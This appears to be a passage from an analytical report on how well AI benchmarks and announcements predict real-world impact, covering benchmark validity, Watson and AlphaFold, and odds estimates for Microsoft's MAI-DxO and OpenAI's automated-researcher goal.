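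In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks whose scores gave usable rankings. Two benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank the models more similarly than two that measure different abilities.

Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks failed the second test. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark ranked models about as similarly as two benchmarks of the same kind did, and a single underlying ability predicted models' answers to both kinds of question about as well as two separate abilities did. A lab that announces better "reasoning" may therefore have a model with more knowledge or better general ability. Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, because two benchmarks for bias, or two for refusing harmful requests, often ranked models in unrelated orders.

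The method of scoring predicted which benchmarks agreed better than the named ability did, particularly when another language model did the grading.

The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in a commercial model's announcement, so a company could report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

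Desai and colleagues are cautious about how much this proves. "Bias" may cover several things, so two good benchmarks for it could disagree. And if one general ability drives most scores, reasoning and knowledge benchmarks will agree even if both are well made. But the patterns held for models from before and after October 2024, so they are probably not specific to one generation of models.

A reader without 53 models to compare can still read ten of the questions and ask what besides the claimed ability would produce the right answers. Anthropic listed GPQA under "graduate-level reasoning", but a model might also answer its questions correctly by knowing a lot of science.

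### Watson in 2011 and AlphaFold in 2018

A fair trial of these signs uses only what people could read at the time. For Watson, that means February 2011.

Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported the five things Ferrucci wanted the quiz to measure: a wide range of topics, complicated language, precision, well-judged confidence, and speed. A doctor would value precision and well-judged confidence, but the quiz didn't test whether Watson could follow a patient's history. IBM's release named no medical test, and doctors at Columbia University were still looking for problems Watson might help with. These doubts don't depend on hindsight, since Morgan (2011), in *IBM, Nuance, and Universities to Commercialize Watson for Medicine*, called medicine "particularly slippery" before the month ended.

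Scientific American also mentioned that IBM was talking to an electronics retailer about using Watson for shopping advice and technical support. This is a useful comparison because Watson had two target domains in the same week.

DeepMind's December 2018 announcement, which survives on a page dated 2022 (Senior, Jumper and Hassabis, *AlphaFold*), also had two of these signs. DeepMind reported progress in predicting protein shapes, as measured by CASP, an outside assessment, and hoped this would lead to cures and to enzymes that break down plastic. It set no deadline and admitted that there was "a lot more work to do" before any measurable effect on disease.

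Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had entered a rival method, wrote that month in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that AlphaFold had made roughly twice the usual progress between contests but hadn't solved the problem. AlQuraishi thought it might be solved in four years if the trend continued, but saw no real reason to expect that. The main CASP score measured a protein's overall shape, while biologists often need the exact positions of a few atoms.

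In the table, "yes" means that a reader could have seen the sign at the time.

| Warning sign | Watson: medicine | Watson: customer support | AlphaFold: protein shapes | AlphaFold: cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prospective study | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agreement with experts as benefit | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden human labour | No | No | No | No |
| Deadline without a measure | Yes | No | No | No |
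| Little feedback | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Different system, same name | No | No | No | No |
| Leaks or training to the test | No | No | No | No |
| Test measures something else | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Signs present** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Level reached by 2026** | 1 at most | 3 | 3, with a good case for 4 | 1 |

Of the nine signs present, seven belong to the two claims that have not been delivered, and the other two were false alarms. One was that nobody had tried Watson on real customers, but businesses later used it for them. The other was AlQuraishi's worry about overall shape, which was right about the 2018 AlphaFold. DeepMind then replaced that version, and within two years the new one passed the accuracy he had in mind, so a reader who used these signs would have been right about the direction but not the speed. The claim about cures is still open, so its three hits could become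 false alarms.

### False alarms and hindsight

Seven hits and two false alarms is a suspiciously good result. Four of the eight signs appeared in no column, and three of those (agreement with experts, hidden labour and a shared name) come largely from what happened to Watson after 2011. They would have helped a hospital considering buying Watson for Oncology in 2017, but not someone reading the news in 2011.

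There are more false alarms elsewhere in the record:

- The questions of SWE-bench Verified had leaked, and programmers now use the models every day.
- AlphaFold 2 and Watson Assistant were both different systems under an old name, and both reached routine use.
- Cancer care gives little feedback, but Watson for Oncology still reached routine use. Anyone who used that sign to predict a lack of measured benefit would have been right.

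Hindsight also makes it easy to leave out signs that would have been wrong about AlphaFold. AlQuraishi reported in 2018 that DeepMind had no plans to release AlphaFold's code, and a sceptic could reasonably have counted secrecy as a ninth sign. That would have been a false alarm, because DeepMind later gave away both the code and more than 200 million predicted structures.

The conditions for a suitable problem have the same weakness. Hassabis presented them in a lecture about AlphaFold's success, and the 2018 announcement did not list any such conditions. The yes and no marks in the table are also easier to assign when the outcome is known. Four claims about two famous systems are also a tiny sample.

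The signs that did appear depend less on hindsight than the others. Psychologists have written about construct validity since 1955, and medical researchers were asking for prospective studies long before Watson. A proper test would score claims whose outcomes are still unknown, save the scores, and count the hits and false alarms in ten years.

### How far to move the estimate

Odds make the adjustment easier to calculate. A 58% chance is the same as odds of about 1.4 to 1. The rule is

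new odds = old odds × (share of delivered claims with the sign ÷ share of undelivered claims with it)

If a warning sign is twice as common among undelivered claims as among delivered ones, the odds halve to 0.7 to 1, which is a chance of 41%. A second sign of the same strength would lower the chance to 26% if the two signs were unrelated, but they usually are related. For example, prospective studies are slow and expensive in domains with little feedback, so counting both the lack of feedback and the absence of such studies partly counts the same evidence twice.

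Nobody has measured these shares for any of the eight signs, so it seems sensible to judge the signs together and let them multiply or divide the odds by three at most. That keeps the chance of routine use between about 30% and 80%. The chance of a measured benefit starts at 6% and rises to only about 16% when every sign favours the claim. If a good field trial has already measured the benefit, a reader should judge that trial directly and give the signs much less weight.

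## Judging two current claims step by step

This section judges two prominent transfer claims whose outcomes are not yet known. Microsoft calls its diagnostic system a step towards "medical superintelligence", and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The probabilities below are this report's own estimates. Several of the inputs are guesses, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate.

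### Microsoft's 304 hard cases

Every week, the New England Journal of Medicine publishes a difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital, often one that took several specialists to solve. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) describes how Microsoft turned 304 of these cases into a benchmark. A program or a doctor reads a description of the patient's initial condition, asks questions, orders tests that add to a virtual bill, and gives a diagnosis. The diagnosis counts as correct if it matches the journal's.

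Microsoft's MAI-DxO system makes an existing language model act as a panel of doctors. The panel suggests diagnoses, chooses the next question or test, and checks the cost and its own reasoning. Using OpenAI's o3 model, MAI-DxO solved 85.5% of the cases. Twenty-one American and British doctors with 5 to 20 years of experience averaged 20%.

The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI. King and Nori wanted a fair comparison with "raw human performance", which is reasonable if the question is who knows more. But a doctor seeing one of these patients would look things up and call a specialist, so the 65-point gap is a poor estimate of what a hospital would gain.

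King and Nori also write that MAI-DxO was both more accurate and cheaper than the doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft's accompanying paper, supports this for a setting that scored about 80% and spent about a fifth less on tests than the doctors did. The setting that reached 85.5% spent more than twice as much as the doctors. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 79% without the panel, so most of the diagnostic skill came from the model, and the panel mainly saved money.

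Medical students learn to consider common diseases first, but an article in The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, raised the possibility that MAI-DxO is only good at diagnosing rare ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 ordinary patients have a rare disease, and MAI-DxO finds eight or nine of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other patients as possibly having a rare disease, about 200 people will undergo needless tests. The benchmark can't show whether the real figure is 2% or zero, because every patient in it had something unusual. King and Nori agree that the system needs testing on everyday cases.

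Doctors would also have to accept the system's advice. Suppose doctors alone would solve 20 of 100 hard cases, MAI-DxO would solve those 20 and 65 more, and the doctors accept its answer in half of the 65. They would then solve about 53% of the cases. Half may be too high, since the clinical officers in the Kenyan trial fully followed only about a fifth of their red alerts.

### Estimating how far MAI-DxO will get

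| Part | Microsoft's claim |
|---|---|
| Who | King and Nori, on Microsoft AI's website |
| What the system did | Solved 85.5% of 304 published cases |
| What carries over | The same panel design, with any language model underneath |
| Target domain | Helping doctors to diagnose complex cases |
| Date and measure | None given; scorer adds the end of 2030 and the delivery level reached |

The wording doesn't commit Microsoft to much. *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, calling the system "a genuine step toward medical superintelligence", which no result could disprove. King and Nori call MAI-DxO a research demonstration and say that Microsoft is arranging tests with health organisations, which must come before any wider release. This caution may come from King and Suleyman's experience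 working on DeepMind's Streams app. But King and Nori also write that this kind of reasoning "has the potential to reshape healthcare", so most readers would expect level 4, a measured benefit.

Based on Microsoft's published cases, the claim is at level 1. The estimates assume it is still at that level. If there has been a field test since then, the estimate for level 2 should be 100% and the others should be higher.

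A sensible reference class is the eight fields of patient care in which the developers of the famous systems made claims: diagnosis, cancer advice, tumour genetics, diabetes, kidney injury, eye disease, breast screening and treatment planning. Systems reached a field test in six of these fields and routine use in four, but clearly showed a benefit in none. From these counts, Laplace's formula gives an estimated chance of 70% for reaching a field test, 50% for routine use and 10% for a clear benefit. The closest precedent, IBM's tool for diagnosis, never reached a field test, which IBM blamed on a lack of demand.

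Three of the eight warning signs are present: there was no prospective study, a wrong diagnosis can go unnoticed for a long time, and the benchmark left out ordinary patients. Leaked answers are a smaller worry, because Microsoft held back the 56 newest cases and MAI-DxO did well on those too. The three signs seem serious enough to halve the odds of routine use and of a measured benefit. They are weak evidence about whether somebody will run a field test, so that estimate stays the same.

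However, MAI-DxO runs on a general language model, which is easier to bring into a clinic than a purpose-built system. Microsoft already sells an AI assistant to clinicians, and its consumer products handle over 50 million health-related sessions a day. These advantages seem to justify multiplying the odds of a field test and of routine use by 1.5, but not the odds of a measured benefit.

| By the end of 2030 | Field test or higher | Routine use or higher | Measured benefit |
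|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered in the reference class | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Base rate | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| After the warning signs | 70% | 33% | 5% |
| After the advantages of a general model: final estimate | 78% | 43% | 5% |
| A more trusting reader | 84% | 65% | 22% |
| A more doubtful reader | 60% | 8% | 4% |

The final estimate is a 22% chance that MAI-DxO never gets past stored cases, a 35% chance that it stops at a field test, a 38% chance that it reaches routine use without a measured benefit, and a 5% chance that it has a measured benefit.

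The trusting reader starts from the seven uses of language models that researchers have studied closely. Six reached a field test, four reached routine use, and one clearly showed a benefit. The base rates used for these three outcomes are 78%, 56% and 22%. This reader ignores the warning signs but still counts Microsoft's reach in its favor.

The doubtful reader keeps the eight medical fields but counts only successes that used AI, which excludes Streams and leaves five field tests. This reader also requires routine use to last, so Watson's discontinued cancer and genetics products don't count as successes, and at most the diabetes app does. One success in eight gives an estimate of 20%, and dividing the odds by three for the warning signs lowers it to 8%. The gap between 65% and 8% therefore comes partly from disagreement about whether a product that hospitals later abandon was a success.

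A randomised trial with ordinary patients would change these estimates most. Half of the doctors would use MAI-DxO, and researchers would check months later which diagnoses had been correct. If good results in such a trial are four times as common among systems that reach routine use as among those that don't, a good result would raise the estimate for routine use from 43% to 75%. A clear failure that was equally strong evidence in the other direction would lower it to 16%. Another high score on published cases would hardly change the estimate, because nobody doubts that MAI-DxO does well on them.

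### How OpenAI counts finished research tasks

OpenAI's claim has a deadline, and the evidence for it comes from real work. Its September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, describes the aim as an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision on deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). OpenAI also announced that it had reached an earlier goal on time: a "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The word "can" makes this goal easy to meet, since a system that finishes one such task in ten would still qualify.

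On November 18, OpenAI published newer figures in a second post, also called *Research acceleration*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share of tasks that agents, AI systems that carry out work on their own, completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
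| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Researchers chose which jobs to give to agents, so these tasks are not a random sample of research. The hours are estimates of how long a person would take. For the September post, OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether each job had succeeded. The agent graded only tasks whose outcome it could find, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones. OpenAI changed its method for the November figures, so some of these rules may no longer apply.

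Leaving out uncertain cases can skew a success rate. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks to agents and the grader can't tell whether 20 of them succeeded. If it marks 46% of the other 80 as successes, the agents completed somewhere between 37 and 57 of the 100 tasks.

What people delegate matters even more. If there were only two kinds of task, with fixed success rates of 79% and 25%, and researchers gave agents only the harder kind in March but 39% of the tasks were the easier kind by October, overall success would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. This example is extreme, but the September post reports that agents were doing noticeably more monitoring by August, and OpenAI warns that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the increase.

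Still, counting only unaided successes is a strict standard. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. The agents also did better on longer tasks than a simple calculation would suggest. If a six-hour task were two three-hour tasks in a row, with unrelated failures, the agents would complete 46% of 46%, or 21%. They completed 35%, though researchers may pick their long tasks more carefully.

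### Whether finished tasks add up to a researcher

If the odds of success keep growing at the rate they did between March and October, agents will complete about 92% of tasks in both groups by March 2028. But a researcher also has to decide which tasks are worth doing, and from January through August, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

OpenAI's researchers, who work with the agents, complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. The change in Codex's contribution between these two models, released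 in the same year, is probably better evidence for OpenAI's goal than the 46% figure.

In a survey of 101 people at the company, the typical respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months' access to the best agents. This shows enthusiasm, but nobody had to make the trade. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

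Some outside evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. The Rundown AI also covers Anthropic's estimate, based partly on Claude's own ratings, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

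METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that METR had no comparison group and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust, which is easier because METR took no payment from Anthropic.

Commentators interpret all this very differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds a doubling of the pace unsurprising. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) Mowshowitz also relays Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will plausibly do nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, before OpenAI's deadline.

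Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examines the longest tasks that agents can finish 80% of the time. The length estimated from benchmarks is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is about 12 minutes by Naam's numbers. This is a strong reason not to infer research ability from benchmarks, and it fits the drop from tests to real work elsewhere in the record. But 80% may be an unfair standard for real work. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, and if a fifth of their requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would barely meet the standard. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison.

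### Estimating OpenAI's chances by March 2028

| Part | OpenAI's claim |
|---|---|
| Who | OpenAI, in its September 2026 post |
| What the system did | Completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks unaided |
| What carries over | Newer models and agents by the same company |
| Target domain | AI research under human supervision |
| Date and measure | March 2028; no measure given, so the scorer adds one |

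OpenAI's agents already help with research every day, so the scorer has to define "researcher". Here it means a system that works on a question that would take a skilled person about a month, chooses and runs the experiments itself, and produces a usable answer at least half the time. Level 2 requires OpenAI to show this on live research. Level 3 requires its staff to hand over such questions routinely, and level 4 requires measurements showing that research goes faster or better as a result.

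The seven studied uses of language models are the best reference class available, though none matches this case exactly. The figures are the same as before, at 78%, 56% and 22%.

The deadline should lower those figures. Five earlier claims came with a date and can now be judged: IBM and Nuance's medical product, DeepMind's plan to take its cooling system beyond data centres within months, Isomorphic's first trials in 2025, Amodei's forecast about code, and OpenAI's research intern. On a generous reading, IBM's product and the research intern arrived on time. Two successes out of five give an estimate of 43%, or odds of 0.75 to 1, which is about half the odds for all announced domains. The deadline therefore halves the odds here.

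OpenAI may have a reason to miss the date on purpose. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes the industry will slow down. After a security incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, and it says it would slow or stop again if it couldn't make a system safe enough.

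Three warning signs are present, as many as for MAI-DxO: people choose the agents' tasks and sometimes rescue them, there is no measure for whether the deadline has been met, and tasks of a few hours don't test research judgment. But OpenAI's evidence comes from live work, which is the most useful sign in a claim's favour, and researchers find out quickly whether code runs. On balance, the signs seem to justify multiplying the odds by 1.5.

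| By the end of March 2028 | Field test or higher | Routine use or higher | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered in the reference class | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Base rate | 78% | 56% | 22% |
| After the deadline | 64% | 38% | 13% |
| After the signs: final estimate | 72% | 48% | 18% |
| A more trusting reader | 91% | 79% | 46% |
| A more doubtful reader | 30% | 14% | 3% |

This leaves a 28% chance that OpenAI shows no such system working on live research by the deadline, a 24% chance that the system gets no further than a field test, and a 30% chance that it comes into routine use without a measured benefit.

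The trusting reader thinks progress is now too fast for old missed deadlines to matter, and so skips the adjustment for them. This reader also triples the odds for the live evidence, the largest increase it supports. The doubtful reader doesn't accept that either IBM's product or the research intern was delivered on time. That leaves none of five delivered on time, which gives an estimate of 14%, or about an eighth of the odds for all domains. This reader therefore divides the odds for every figure by eight and gives no credit for the live evidence.

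OpenAI may well announce success regardless of what an outside scorer concludes. It has had one such goal before and declared it met, so Laplace's formula gives about a 67% chance that it will do so again. The gap between that and the 48% for routine use roughly measures how much the missing definition matters.

The most informative evidence would be agents' success rate on month-long questions from OpenAI researchers' plans. Someone outside the company would pick the questions at random, grade the answers, and include every failure and uncertain case in the results. If agents completed half of the questions unaided in 2027, the estimate for routine use would rise to 79%, assuming that result is four times as likely if OpenAI succeeds as if it fails. If they completed hardly any, the estimate would fall to 19%, assuming that result is similarly strong evidence against success. Such a test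 may be hard to arrange, because a person would need a month to produce an answer to compare with the agent's. These abilities are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.
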